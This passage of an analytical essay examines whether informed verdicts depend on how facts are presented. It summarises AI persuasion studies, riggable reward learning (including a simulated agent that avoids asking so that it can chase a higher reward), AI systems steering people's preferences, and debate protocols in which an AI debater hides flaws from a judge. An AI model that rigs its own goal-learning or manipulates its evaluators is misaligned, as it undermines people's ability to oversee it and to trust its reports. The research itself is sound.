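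The follow-up study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), covers 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. It first appeared in June 2026 as *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*. Elite competitive debaters, who had chosen the issues and researched them in advance, moved opinion by 8.3 points, and AI systems moved it by 4.6 points more. The AI systems also wrote much more. When the researchers limited them to messages about as short and slow as the debaters', the average number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12, and the AI systems did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching.

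Neither project included a system that could use only true claims, so neither directly shows that true claims are enough. The indirect evidence suggests that falsehood contributes little. When the 2025 team told one model to use fabricated information, the model made more inaccurate claims but was not significantly more persuasive. Across all conditions in that project, inaccurate claims added no persuasion once the total number of claims was taken into account. In the 2026 experiments, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion.

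A truthful system would therefore probably persuade about as well if it could find as many things to say, but it might not find as many, since false claims are easier to come up with. Listeners might not be able to tell whether a system was truthful. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with people's sense that their partner had lied or made things up. This also matters for unravelling, which assumes that the listener can rely on what the informer does say.

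These results show that a short exchange can move an average verdict by around ten points, which would be enough to take the director from 45 to 55 and get the contract signed. They don't show how much of the persuasion was manipulation. Someone who hears 37 claims about housing policy may learn something and have good reason to change her mind. The experiments also didn't test whether the same person would have moved the opposite way after an equally long conversation with a system arguing the other side.

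When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants in the opinion experiments again five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. But a director who signs at the end of the conversation signs when the effect is strongest, and people who rate AI outputs usually do so right away too.

### Steering values through facts

In *Our values are underdefined, changeable, and manipulable*, Armstrong generalizes from the survey about journalists. He argues that if people's future values depend on contingent facts, a sufficiently powerful and intelligent agent can steer those values by controlling the facts. If the director gives more weight to losses after reading about the bankruptcy first, whoever chooses the reading order influences that weight.

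He does not think we can simply remove the contingent influences. Without them, many values would be undefined, and an AI system that tried to satisfy people's values would have no basis for choosing what to do. Any way of settling those values also involves a choice. For example, somebody has to decide whether what people do when drunk reveals their true values, and that person will probably be sober when deciding.

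The argument also depends on the agent being able to predict how the facts will affect someone. If the director's attitude to risk varied with what she had for breakfast in a way nobody could foresee, it would be contingent, but nobody could steer it. The model that predicted changes of mind in the 2025 experiments had some success, though limited so far.

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, make the worry precise for an agent that learns its goal while acting. Their example is a child who will become a banker or a doctor, and who settles the matter by asking one parent. Success as a banker is worth 10 and success as a doctor is worth 1, so the child does better if the answer is "banker". Whether the child can exploit this depends on what the parents would say:

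- If the parents are sure to agree, asking either one reveals a fact that was already settled. The learning process is *uninfluenceable*.
- If each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other, the child can't expect to gain by choosing one of them. The process is *unriggable*. It is still influenceable, because when the parents disagree, the choice of parent decides the career.
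- If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can choose a career by choosing whom to ask. The process is *riggable*.

More exactly, a learning process ρ gives the probability of each reward function R (a numerical statement of the goal) after a complete history h of actions and observations. It is unriggable if the agent's policy makes no difference to the expected reward function, which is the average of the possible reward functions weighted by their probabilities. It is uninfluenceable if there is a fixed rule η linking each possible environment μ to reward functions, such that

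P(R | h, ρ) = Σ_μ P(R | η, μ) · P(μ | h, ξ)

where ξ is the agent's prior belief about which environment it is in. The agent's actions can then change what it knows about the environment, but not which goal is right there.

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but an unriggable process can still go badly wrong. Suppose a fair coin decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is meant to win. Before the toss, it can reverse its goal so that it is rewarded for losing. It still has an even chance of being rewarded for a white win or a black win, but it will earn more reward with the reversed goal because losing on purpose is easy.

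Riggable processes cause more trouble. In one simulation, both parents were certain to say "doctor", and the agent's model included this. It learned to ask neither parent, so that its goal stayed officially undecided, and went to collect the banker's money. An AI system that could predict the director's refusal might likewise do better by never raising the question.

In the director's case, the system's goal is to do what she would approve of once informed. Suppose it can predict her reactions. If she would give the same verdict after every admissible presentation, her verdict depends only on her and the facts, and the process of learning it is uninfluenceable. If she would sign after p and refuse after q, the system can choose her verdict by choosing the presentation, so the process is riggable.

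Armstrong and colleagues show how to make any learning process uninfluenceable. Whatever the agent actually does, it pursues the goal it would have learned by following a fixed default policy. It can't gain by choosing which parent to ask, because only the answer from the parent the default policy would have consulted counts. But somebody has to choose the default. In the simulations it led to the mother, so her answer counted as correct, but a different default could have led to the father, who might have disagreed. Choosing a default policy is therefore like choosing the canonical presentation p\*, and needs the same kind of justification. A guarantee against rigging may also mean giving up later corrections, because a learning process that people can modify while it is running is almost certainly riggable.

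In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) model a person who evaluates an AI's actions from a cognitive state, θ, which includes beliefs, emotions and preferences. The AI's actions can change θ over time. A situation is *normatively ambiguous* if no policy is optimal by the standards of every state the person could reach. For example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories. At first he would hate this and score it −100, but it would turn him into a conspiracy theorist who scores further exposure at +100. The original Bob never wants to see such material, even if he later becomes a believer, while the converted Bob always does, so no policy is optimal by both standards.

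Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives for a system in this position and find a flaw in each. Six of them differ in whose evaluation counts:

| Whose evaluation counts | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Bob's at each moment | Over three or more steps, the approval of the converted Bob outweighs the first objection |
| Bob's at the end | The first objection doesn't count at all |
| Bob's at the start | His opinions get locked in, even if he starts as a conspiracy theorist |
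| That of Bob as he would have become without the AI | The AI cannot help him improve on that |
| That of one privileged version of Bob | Somebody has to choose the version |
| That of every version he could reach | Often only doing nothing is acceptable |

One of the other two objectives forbids any influence, which may leave the system with almost nothing it can do. The other ignores the future, but the system can still influence people in ways that bring immediate reward, as clickbait does. Carroll and colleagues think standard RLHF most resembles judging by Bob at the end, because raters evaluate an answer after it has affected them.

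### Telling informing from manipulating

One response is to allow AI systems to inform people but not to manipulate them. That line is hard to draw when we don't already know which verdict is right. If a question has an independent answer, we can compare that answer with what people believe afterwards.

The structure of Bob's case isn't enough to judge it. Carroll and colleagues point out that another story with the same mathematics can seem quite different. A tutor might make a reluctant pupil practise the violin until the pupil comes to love it. Like Bob, the pupil objects at first and approves later, but most people would call this good teaching.

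Even if an AI system says nothing false, it can be unclear whether it is informing people or manipulating them. In *On the limits of idealized values*, Joe Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no false statements or direct logical errors but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist learns that it would do the same to her. She could regard the novel as brainwashing, or as offering a more compelling vision of life that she hasn't yet seen. Asking her won't settle which it is, because she will object before reading it and approve afterwards. Researchers at the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, treat subtle manipulation as a problem in its own right.

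Carlsmith considers a criterion for suspect persuasion, which he credits to discussion with Carl Shulman, but thinks it is inadequate. The criterion is that persuasion is suspect if it would have worked whatever its content. An orator or a pattern of pixels that could convince an audience of anything would fail this test. But people also become attached to the town where they grew up, and would have become just as attached to a different one, and we don't usually think of this as brainwashing. A natural reason to distrust such influences is that they don't track the truth, but that reason doesn't apply if there is no independent truth about what to value. Some manipulation may also work *because* of its content. The novel may be an example, since we couldn't expect it to have the same effect with an arbitrary message.

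The criterion looks more useful if we apply it to the informer's method instead of a single message. The system that shows the director four favourable facts relies on their content. But its method is to show the four facts that best support a chosen conclusion, and that method could equally have made her refuse, so her verdict depends on which conclusion the system was supporting. With nine favourable facts and one unfavourable one, the method could not have produced a refusal, because even the four least favourable facts total +2. We can make this comparison without knowing what she ought to decide.

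But when the method could have produced either verdict, the test doesn't show which one to trust. It also gives the wrong kind of answer about the novel. If an equally truthful novel would have strengthened the reader's altruism, her values depend on which book she happens to read. If no such novel exists, the egoist novel passes the test, but knowing this beforehand would do little to reassure her about reading it.

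Another approach is to tell people how the informer chose what to say. This works well for the ten facts, since a director who learns that she saw the best four will discount them. But it may not help with the novel, because the altruist already knows how the novel will affect her, and after reading it she may be glad of the effect.

One can also judge the informer by its aim. A system that would have chosen the same presentation whichever verdict followed isn't steering the director towards either one. This test distinguishes informing from deliberate steering without assuming a right verdict, but it is hard to apply from outside, because a presentation chosen to get a signature may be identical to one chosen to be clear. Even a system that passed the test would have to mention either the yearly saving or the bankruptcy first, and that choice might decide whether she signs.

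## Do more information and longer reflection bring verdicts together?

A defender of the fully informed verdict can accept all the experiments so far and deny that they matter, because nobody in them was fully informed. On this view, presentation affects early leanings but not the fully informed verdict. A director who reads about the bankruptcy first may initially lean towards refusing. Given every fact and unlimited time, she would reread the dull clauses, notice what she had missed and correct for whatever struck her first. If she had started with the yearly saving, she would have corrected for that instead and reached the same verdict.

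This is probably the best reply to the argument for indeterminacy. Someone who gives it can accept the psychological findings and deny only that *sufficiently long* presentations lead to different verdicts. If they are right, nobody needs to find a canonical presentation. Longer presentations do seem able to remove some causes of order effects. Rereading restores faded evidence, and a reader with enough time would find both the trap in the three clauses and the discounts that can be combined.

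### How opinions about facts merge

A theorem supports the defender's view about beliefs. Suppose the director and her deputy both think the supplier is either reliable, with 10 per cent of deliveries late, or unreliable, with 40 per cent late. The director gives "reliable" a probability of 0.9 and the deputy gives it 0.1, so the director puts the chance that the next delivery is late at 13 per cent and the deputy puts it at 37 per cent. Twenty deliveries then arrive, two of them late. If both update by Bayes' rule, the director's forecast is now about 10 per cent and the deputy's is about 13 per cent.

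David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a general result of this kind in 1962. QuantEcon's lecture on the theorem, *Merging of Opinions*, considers two people who start with different probabilities, P and Q, and watch the same endless stream of data. If every event with zero probability under P also has zero probability under Q, then, with probability 1 under Q, their forecasts will *merge*, meaning the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any future event shrinks towards zero. If P and Q give zero probability to exactly the same events, both people expect their forecasts to merge. *The Role of Absolute Continuity in "Merging of Opinions" and "Rational Learning"* (Miller and Sanchirico, 1996) describes this condition as agreement on which events are possible.

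The condition is stricter than it sounds. Suppose the director is certain that each delivery has a 10 per cent chance of being late, and the deputy is certain that the chance is 40 per cent. They agree that any run of twenty deliveries could happen. But the director is sure that the share of late deliveries will approach 10 per cent in the long run, and the deputy thinks that is impossible. So the director will always forecast 10 per cent and the deputy 40 per cent, however many deliveries they see.

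The theorem also puts no limit on how long agreement might take, and it applies only to what people can observe. The supplier might be punctual out of honesty or out of fear of a penalty. If both explanations predict the same deliveries, people can never tell from the delivery record which is right.

Even so, the theorem helps the defender. If one reading order leaves the director with a probability of 0.9 and another would have left her with 0.1, the two probabilities are like different starting points. Later evidence can make the gap negligible, as long as she updates correctly from then on and neither order has led her to rule out something the other left open.

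### Why values need not merge

Suppose the director and her deputy now agree on every forecast, but she weights losses at 1.2 and he weights them at 2.5. On the earlier figures, signing is justified only if the weight is below 1.8, so she signs and he refuses. More deliveries won't bring them together, because any delivery record is equally probable whether the right weight is 1.2 or 2.5. In Bayesian terms, every observation has a likelihood ratio of 1:1 on this question, so it leaves the odds unchanged.

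The defender could treat the weight the director gives to losses as a fact she can learn about herself. After living through a bad year, she would know better how much she minded it. Her opinions about herself could then converge, like her opinions about the supplier, whichever facts she read first. This works if how much she minds losses stays the same while she learns about it. If reading about the bankruptcy makes her mind losses more, the weight she gives them will depend on the order in which she reads, and she could be right about herself after either order.

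Carlsmith makes a more general version of this point in his essay on idealized values. Many people who think a person's good depends on her desires also agree with Hume that she cannot learn what to want for its own sake from facts about the world. If she can't learn this from what she knows now, Carlsmith argues, there is no reason to expect that she could learn it from perfect knowledge. She would still have to settle the conflicts among her desires.

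### Would fully rational people want the same things?

The philosopher Michael Smith was more hopeful in *The Moral Problem* (1994). He held that a person has reasons for action only if the desires of all fully rational people would converge, and that we have some grounds for expecting them to. He defined a fully rational person as someone who has all the relevant true beliefs, has no false ones and deliberates correctly, which includes imagining the options properly and trying to make her desires coherent. The definition does not require any particular desire, so convergence would be a substantial discovery.

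David Sobel, whose case against fully informed advisers came up earlier, was one of Smith's critics. In *Do the desires of rational agents converge?* (1999), he first asks what convergence would involve, since even fully rational people will presumably differ over beer and wine. Smith replied that such preferences belong to a person's circumstances. A beer drinker can agree that he would have reason to go to the wine bar if he preferred wine, so he and a wine drinker agree about what to do in each situation.

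This works for tastes, but people also have what Allan Gibbard calls ideals. Someone who dislikes spinach would be happy to eat it if he liked it, but someone who opposes cruelty wants not to be cruel even if he would enjoy it. Sobel concludes that fully rational people would have to agree about which preferences are tastes and which are ideals, and then agree on the ideals. They would have to agree even on personal ideals, such as wanting to dress fashionably whatever one's future self may prefer, although people who hold such ideals do not think reason requires them of anyone.

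The director's attitude to losses is a problem for Smith whether it is a taste or an ideal. If it is a taste, all rational people can agree that she should follow whatever weight she gives to losses, but this doesn't produce a single verdict if that weight depends on what she read first. If it is an ideal, Smith needs a reason to think that rational people would come to share it.

Smith's main evidence was that moral argument tends to produce agreement, and that it has resolved some disagreements that once looked permanent. Sobel answers that much of this agreement arose for the wrong reasons. The arguments contained factual and logical mistakes, people who might have objected could not, and the winning side often persuaded people for reasons other than the quality of its case. The participants also usually shared a culture and a moral vocabulary, so they may have agreed more than they realised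 at the start. Smith needs cases in which sound argument alone brought together people with radically different values. Religious authority also produced much of the agreement in the historical record, which weakens Smith's evidence because he largely agrees with Derek Parfit that religious belief held back moral reasoning.

In *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, Smith (2024) accepts that the argument of his earlier book failed. He imagines two excellent philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon, who each adjust their principles and intuitions until they fit together, taking the other's premises into account. Shinger ends up a utilitarian, while Shcanlon ends up a contractualist who accepts duties that a utilitarian would reject. We could tell which of them had reasoned from bad premises only if we knew what is really desirable, which convergence was supposed to establish.

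Smith has replaced the argument with one about what it takes to be a good agent, in the sense in which a parasite can be good at living off its host. An ideal agent does what she has most reason to do, and does so *robustly*, meaning she would still do it if circumstances were somewhat different. Her own later desires or other people could get in the way. Smith concludes that all ideal agents want everyone to be able to learn and to satisfy their desires, and want not to interfere with anyone who is doing so. A follower of Hume can reply that this robustness is just one more thing a person may or may not care about. Smith also says that an ideal agent has to balance these desires against each other and against her other desires according to their strengths. So even if his argument succeeds, the two shared desires might rule out a contract that cheats customers, but they don't determine how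 much weight to give a bad year.

Smith's failure does not refute the reply to indeterminacy, because he was defending the much stronger claim that every possible rational being would converge. Sobel rightly asks for evidence about people who start far apart. The reply requires only that the different informed versions of one person converge, and they all start with the same upbringing, vocabulary and tastes. Sobel's complaint that past agreement came from a shared culture therefore has much less force here.

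### Books, experiences and long walks

Carlsmith's argument about path dependence applies to a single person. Suppose she will learn a certain fact, read a certain novel and have a certain experience before giving her final verdict. He suggests that she might end up valuing very different things depending on the order in which these happen. Ordinary life often seems to work like this. In his example, a man meets Suzy, who loves the Stoics and is into cryptocurrency. He moves to Delaware with her, reads Seneca and starts spending time with libertarians. He might have read Seneca eventually anyway, but by then he could have responded to it differently.

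Carlsmith allows that the different routes might converge, but his example shows why eventually reading everything doesn't guarantee it. An early book can change what a reader notices in later ones, which friends she makes and which of her own reactions she trusts. Rereading that book later doesn't make her a first-time reader again.

Longer reflection might also make her verdict firmer while leaving it dependent on the route she took to it. Pólya's urn is a simple model of this from probability theory. An urn contains one red ball and one blue ball, and someone repeatedly draws a ball at random and puts it back with another of the same colour. With probability 1, the share of red balls converges to some value, but that value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the early draws influence it most. If thinking about the contract as a gamble makes the director slightly more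 likely to think of it that way next time, she could become very sure of a verdict that she reached partly by accident. Nobody knows how closely human reflection resembles the urn, and the resemblance would be weaker for a person who regularly looks for the other side of a question, since that is like adding balls of the opposite colour to the one drawn.

In *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay in Forethought's *Better Futures* series, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse doubt that most people would converge on an accurate view of what makes the future good and be motivated to act on it. People already agree on the value of health, wealth and autonomy, but these are useful for almost any goal, so the agreement may not last once people have plenty of all three. Social pressure to conform also hides some disagreement. And people have done very little moral reflection so far, so the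 similarity of their current views is weak evidence that they would still agree after much more.

They expect advanced AI to remove many factual mistakes and errors of reasoning. They suggest that each person could run billions of simulated reflections, each lasting the equivalent of millions of years. But they think people could still differ on many "free parameters", such as which experiences are best, how much weight to give intuitions against simple principles, and how far to move from their present views. If there are no objective moral facts, they see no reason why reflection should lead everyone to the same answers on all of these. If there are, they think agreement is more likely, but people might not be moved to act on what they had learned.

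The walking analogy partly assumes its conclusion. Walkers spread out if they choose their directions more or less at random, but if they are heading downhill into the same valley, a longer walk brings them closer together. The dispute is about whether reflection similarly leads people toward the same conclusions. MacAskill and Moorhouse also set a very demanding standard for convergence, because they think small differences in values could make people disagree about almost all of a future's value. But the director only has to decide whether to sign. If one route leaves her weighting losses at 2.0 and another at 2.3, her values have not fully converged, but she refuses both times.

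The billions of simulated reflections could in principle test this. If reflections that started from one person and took different routes nearly always reached the same verdict, the defender would be right about that person and that question. For now, the evidence comes from experiments with people.

### What would count as evidence

Experiments on reflection and discussion can produce three findings that are easy to confuse:

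- **Opinions change.** People give different answers after a briefing, a discussion or time to think.
- **People move closer together.** They disagree with one another less at the end than at the start.
- **The route makes no difference.** The same person would have reached the same verdict if the material had come to her in another way.

The reply to indeterminacy needs the last of these, and the other two don't establish it. Two rooms of directors, each divided over the contract, could hear the same facts in a different order. The room that heard about the bankruptcy first could end up refusing unanimously, while the room that heard about the saving first could end up signing unanimously. Opinions in each room would have changed and moved closer together, but the verdict would have depended on which fact the directors heard first.

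A split ballot can test whether the route matters by giving each group a different route through information and reflection, instead of a different version of a single question. As before, a difference between the groups shows that the route mattered for at least some people, while matching results are weaker evidence that it didn't.

### Philosophers and trolleys

Professional philosophers are a good test of whether training and long reflection help. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) presented pairs of moral cases in different orders to philosophers and two comparison groups. One pair came from the trolley problem. In the Switch case, a person can save five people from a runaway vehicle by diverting it onto a track where it will kill one. In the Push case, the only way to save the five is to push someone into its path. Other pairs compared a drunk driver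 who kills someone with one who harms nobody, or snatching a life preserver from a drowning person with failing to offer one's own.

The order affected the philosophers about as much as everyone else. People who saw Push first were more likely to judge Push and Switch equivalent, mainly because their opinion of Switch changed. Order also affected which general principles philosophers endorsed afterwards, including the doctrine of double effect, which treats harm as worse when it is a means to saving others than when it is a side effect.

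The results for the principles are more relevant here than the ratings of the cases, because everyone has seen both cases by the time they judge the principles. Someone who rates Switch first has seen less than someone who rates it second, as with the questions about journalists. But the results for the principles were less consistent. Philosophers showed the expected effect for double effect and for the principle about luck, but not for the one about acts and omissions, while non-philosophers showed the reverse. Schwitzgebel and Cushman later called this evidence tentative.

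Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, tried several ways to reduce the effects. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, including 104 professors who specialised in ethics, and 921 people with graduate degrees in other subjects. Participants rated two trolley cases from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad). They also answered two questions like the disease problem, one in each wording. The researchers asked half the participants to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing each case, and made them wait at least 15 seconds before answering.

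None of this reduced the order or framing effects. Philosophers were as susceptible as the others, and the effects were no smaller among people who knew the trolley problem, claimed expertise on the issue or said they already had a stable opinion. *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, a guest post on the philosophy site Daily Nous, reports that later studies have confirmed the findings on philosophers. Philosophers don't seem to be a special case. Schwitzgebel and Cushman cite a 2014 study in which intelligence analysts were *more* likely than college students to show the framing effect in the disease problem.

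These results are awkward for the defender, because many of the philosophers had presumably been thinking about such cases for years. But fifteen seconds is a short time to reflect, and the people who said they had stable opinions may have been wrong. A rating can also shift for reasons that have little to do with the rater's considered view. Someone who has just condemned pushing may feel she should condemn the switch too, to be consistent, and might change her mind about both cases by the following week. So the experiments show that expertise doesn't protect people's immediate answers from order effects, but they leave open what the same philosophers would say after discussing the two orders with each other.

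### Hearing both sides

James Druckman (2004) tested a version of that remedy in *Political Preference Formation*. Participants read problems like the disease problem in one of two wordings. Some answered straight away, some also saw the opposite wording, and some discussed the problem in small groups, where either everyone had seen the same wording or people had seen different ones. Seeing the opposite wording or talking in a mixed group greatly reduced the framing effect, and often eliminated it.

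This is some of the best evidence for the defender. People who began with different descriptions reached much the same verdict, on average, after learning of the other one. This contrasts with Kahneman and Tversky's puzzled participants, who had also seen both versions. One possible explanation is that people have to compare two wordings when they see them as descriptions of one problem, but can answer each on its own terms when they see them as separate questions.

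Timing may also matter. *Dynamic Public Opinion* (Dennis Chong and Druckman 2010) studied competing political messages that reached people days or weeks apart. Most people gave more weight to the latest message, because the effect of the earlier one had faded. People who processed the information more deliberately had more stable attitudes, but gave extra weight to what they had heard earlier. Careful thought reversed the order effect without removing it, even though both groups heard both sides, which is roughly what Carlsmith's worry would predict. A director who reads a long contract over several weeks is in a similar position, although she can reread the earlier pages.

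### Deliberative polls

Deliberative polls give people far more information and time. The organisers recruit a representative sample, send out balanced briefing material, and bring participants together to talk in moderated small groups and question experts who disagree with each other. America in One Room brought more than 500 American registered voters to Texas for a long weekend in September 2019 to discuss immigration, health care, the economy, the environment and foreign policy. A control group answered the same survey questions without attending.

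In *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (2021), James Fishkin and colleagues report large changes in opinion after deliberation, many of which brought the parties closer together. Among Republicans, support for making undocumented immigrants return home before applying to live in the United States fell from roughly 80 to 40 per cent. Among Democrats, support for a government savings bond for every newborn child fell from roughly 60 to 20 per cent.

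The control group is good evidence that the weekend caused the changes. But it only allows a comparison between deliberating and not deliberating, and everyone who deliberated received the same briefing. So the poll supports the claims that opinions change and that people can move closer together, but it provides almost no evidence about whether a different, equally balanced weekend would have led to the same opinions. Someone who trusts the new opinions more has to rely on the quality of the process, because a briefing that steered people could have produced an equally large change.

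The small groups provide a little more evidence, because each discusses the same material separately. If the conversation largely determined the verdict, one might expect members of each group to end up thinking alike. In *Deliberative Distortions?*, Robert Luskin and colleagues (2022) examined 2,601 combinations of group and issue from 21 deliberative polls and found no strong or routine tendency for members' opinions to become more alike, or for groups to move towards an extreme. That is mildly reassuring, although a group's conversation could change its members' opinions without making them more uniform.

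In one poll, held in and around New Haven, Connecticut, half the participants discussed expanding the local airport and then sharing tax revenue between towns, while the other half discussed the topics in reverse order. Cynthia Farrar and colleagues (2010), in *Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects*, used this design to separate the effect of discussing a topic from the effect of preparing for the event. Discussion changed opinions about revenue sharing, which few people had thought about, much more than opinions about the airport, which was already a prominent local issue.

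The New Haven experiment varied the order of two topics but not the order of the arguments within each. It is therefore not the direct test proposed earlier, in which everyone gets all the material on one question but in different orders.

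## Can a fixed procedure for informing people give a single answer?

Nobody has yet shown that more information or longer reflection would make one person's verdicts converge. Someone who needs a standard now could instead specify how the director learns the facts and treat her verdict afterwards as the informed one. Proposed procedures range from a standard briefing to a simulated person who reflects for as long as she likes. Each specifies some of how the facts are presented and leaves the rest to its designer.

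### One briefing, or an average of many

The company could write one template for all contract briefings, with costs before benefits, at most twenty pages, an afternoon to read them and a decision the next morning. An AI system could then no longer choose the order, length, medium or pace to produce a particular verdict. But if the director would refuse after reading about the bankruptcy first and sign after reading about the saving first, then whoever put costs first in the template effectively decided against this contract, perhaps years before it was drafted. Even with a fixed template, the answer may not be repeatable, because people sometimes rate the same thing very differently on different occasions.

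Averaging over presentations seems fairer than singling one out. Each admissible presentation would go to a fresh copy of the director, and the copies would vote. This works well for the order of the facts, because everyone can agree on how many orders there are, and giving each order one vote treats all the facts alike. But there is no agreed list of wordings or media, so the result depends on how someone counts them.

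Suppose there are five briefings. Three are written documents, each of which would lead her to approve the contract. The other two are a film and an interactive simulation, each of which would lead her to reject it. Approval wins 3 to 2 if each briefing gets one vote, but loses 2 to 1 if each medium gets one vote. Releasing the film in three lengths would change the count by briefing to 4 to 3 against approval, even though the extra versions contain nothing new.

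Any such rule gives written briefings some share, w, of the total weight, and approval wins if w is more than 1/2. If each briefing counts equally, w is 3/5, and if each medium counts equally, it is 1/3. One could also weight briefings by how often companies use them or by how much readers remember, but each of these rules would have to be justified. One must also choose between votes and scores. If each written briefing leads to a score of 55, the film to 30 and the simulation to 20, the average across the five briefings is 43. A company that signs only when the average is above 50 would then refuse a contract that won the vote by three briefings to two.

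Philosophers of probability have a similar problem when they try to treat all possibilities as equally likely. In a version of an example by Bas van Fraassen, a factory makes cubes with sides of up to one metre. If all side lengths are equally likely, half of the cubes have sides shorter than 50 centimetres. If all volumes are equally likely, only an eighth have sides that short. The description of the factory gives no reason to prefer either assumption.

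### Debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes informing a human judge through a debate instead of a briefing written in advance. Two AI systems answer a question and take turns making short statements, and the judge decides which of them gave the most useful true information. In one example, Alice recommends Alaska for a holiday and Bob recommends Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one side gives up because it doubts that it could change the judge's mind again. This may happen long after the judge first feels sure.

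If lying is harder than refuting a lie, a judge can settle questions far beyond her own abilities, because the debaters narrow their disagreement to a small point she can check. Suppose one debater, Alice, says how many prime numbers there are below a billion. She must also say how many are in each half of the range. If her total is wrong, at least one of those counts is wrong too, and the other debater, Bob, says which. They then repeat the process on that half. After about thirty halvings, the judge only has to check whether a single number is prime. Irving and colleagues show that, with perfect debaters and a suitable fast algorithm as judge, such games can solve every problem in PSPACE, the very large class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes.

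If both sides play perfectly, a fixed judge and fixed rules also give one answer. In any finite game where two players alternate, see every move and cannot draw, one of them can force a win. But this is true of bad judges as well as good ones. For example, if the director always sided with whoever spoke last, the last speaker would win every debate.

The rules can decide the result even if the judge has no such bias. Suppose each system may mention one fact, and the director's verdict depends only on which two facts she hears, whatever their order:

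| Fact for signing | Against: the bankruptcy | Against: slow deliveries |
|---|---|---|
| The yearly saving | Refuse | Sign |
| The supplier's good record with similar firms | Sign | Refuse |

The saving makes up for slow deliveries but not for a risk of ruin. The good record persuades her that the bankruptcy was unusual, but it doesn't address the slow deliveries. Whichever system speaks second can therefore choose a fact that wins. If the systems speak simultaneously, neither has a better strategy than choosing at random, and she signs half the time.

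Irving and colleagues found a similar advantage in an experiment with handwritten digits. One AI player argued for the correct digit and another for a wrong one, and they took turns revealing six pixels to a judge, a small neural network that could not see the rest of the image. The judge identified 59.4 per cent of digits from six random pixels, but the honest player won 88.9 per cent of debates. It won 87.4 per cent when it moved first and 90.4 per cent when it moved second. When the liar didn't have to commit to one wrong digit in advance, the honest player won 67.4 per cent moving first and 81.5 per cent moving second. The judge didn't see the order in which the pixels were revealed, so the difference reflects the chance to respond rather than an order effect in the judge.

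As a remedy, Irving and colleagues suggest having the debaters make their statements simultaneously, or holding two debates with the speaking order reversed and making one decision about both. The second remedy could give the director all four facts, but she would still have to hear one debate before the other.

### Experiments with human judges

The early experiments with debate gave mixed results. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) describes small debates that OpenAI researchers organised in 2020 to find the limits of the method, mostly on simple but counterintuitive physics questions. Other researchers then tried debates of one or two turns on questions about short stories, and found no significant improvement in judges' accuracy. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* found a significant improvement on questions from the same collection. According to *Training Language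 Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), the researchers behind the 2023 paper gave three possible reasons for the difference: their debates lasted until the judge chose to stop, the judge could not read the story at all, and the judge could question the debaters. So debate's success may depend on details of presentation that the basic idea does not specify.

Debate is usually compared with *consultancy*, in which a single AI adviser argues for one answer. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarises several experiments in which judges were less accurate under consultancy than under debate when the adviser had to defend the wrong answer half the time. The adviser caused many of the human judges' mistakes by obscuring the relevant evidence.

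*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger study of 507 people and ten scientific topics, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. The researchers chose participants so that about half began with a false general belief about their topic. Reading a debate raised accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent, while consultancy left it at about 50 per cent. The gain from debate is encouraging, but the debate group started below 50 per cent, the score expected from guessing, so even random answers would have improved its accuracy. Random answers would not have improved the accuracy of the consultancy group, which started at 51 per cent.

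Carro and colleagues also produced each debate in two versions, with the order of arguments swapped. This keeps order from biasing the overall result, but each participant saw only one debate, so it doesn't show whether the same person would have decided differently after the other version. They didn't let one debater respond to the other within a round because earlier work had found this could favour the second speaker.

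Other recent results suggest that debate is vulnerable to bias and that other procedures can also be useful. In a small study of biased human judges, *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) found that nothing the judges based their reasoning on protected them from the bias. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) has AI systems check each other's claims cooperatively, and reports that this improved judge accuracy by an average of 12.9 per cent. Irving and colleagues asked for experiments on moral questions, but most of the evidence so far is about factual ones.

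### Debates about arguments too large to check

A debater can also hide a flaw where nobody can find it. Suppose Alice claims that a very large number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. A quick test shows that it isn't prime, but finding its factors would take far too long. Alice divides the possible factors into ranges and says that none of the ranges contains one. Bob knows that at least one claim is false, but he can't say which. Researchers call this the *obfuscated arguments problem*, and it also appeared in practice in the earlier debate research.

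Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, respond by changing Bob's job:

1. Alice, the *prover*, answers the question and breaks her argument into subclaims.
2. Bob, the *estimator*, gives a probability that each subclaim is true.
3. Alice picks a subclaim to examine and says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right.
4. They repeat the process on that subclaim until they reach one that a human can judge directly.

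Alice gains from Bob's errors only if she correctly says in which direction he was wrong. If one of her hundred claims is false and neither of them knows which, Bob can give each claim a 1 per cent chance of being false, so Alice can gain very little.

In return, Alice must use arguments that can survive small errors. A step in her argument is *ρ-stable* if, whenever each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε. Suppose she argues that most studies support a drug, and two-thirds of them do. Reversing the majority would require overturning a quarter of the supporting studies, so ρ is 4. If only 50 of 99 studies supported the drug, overturning any one of them would be enough, and ρ would be 50. The protocol rejects arguments that are too fragile, even if they are correct.

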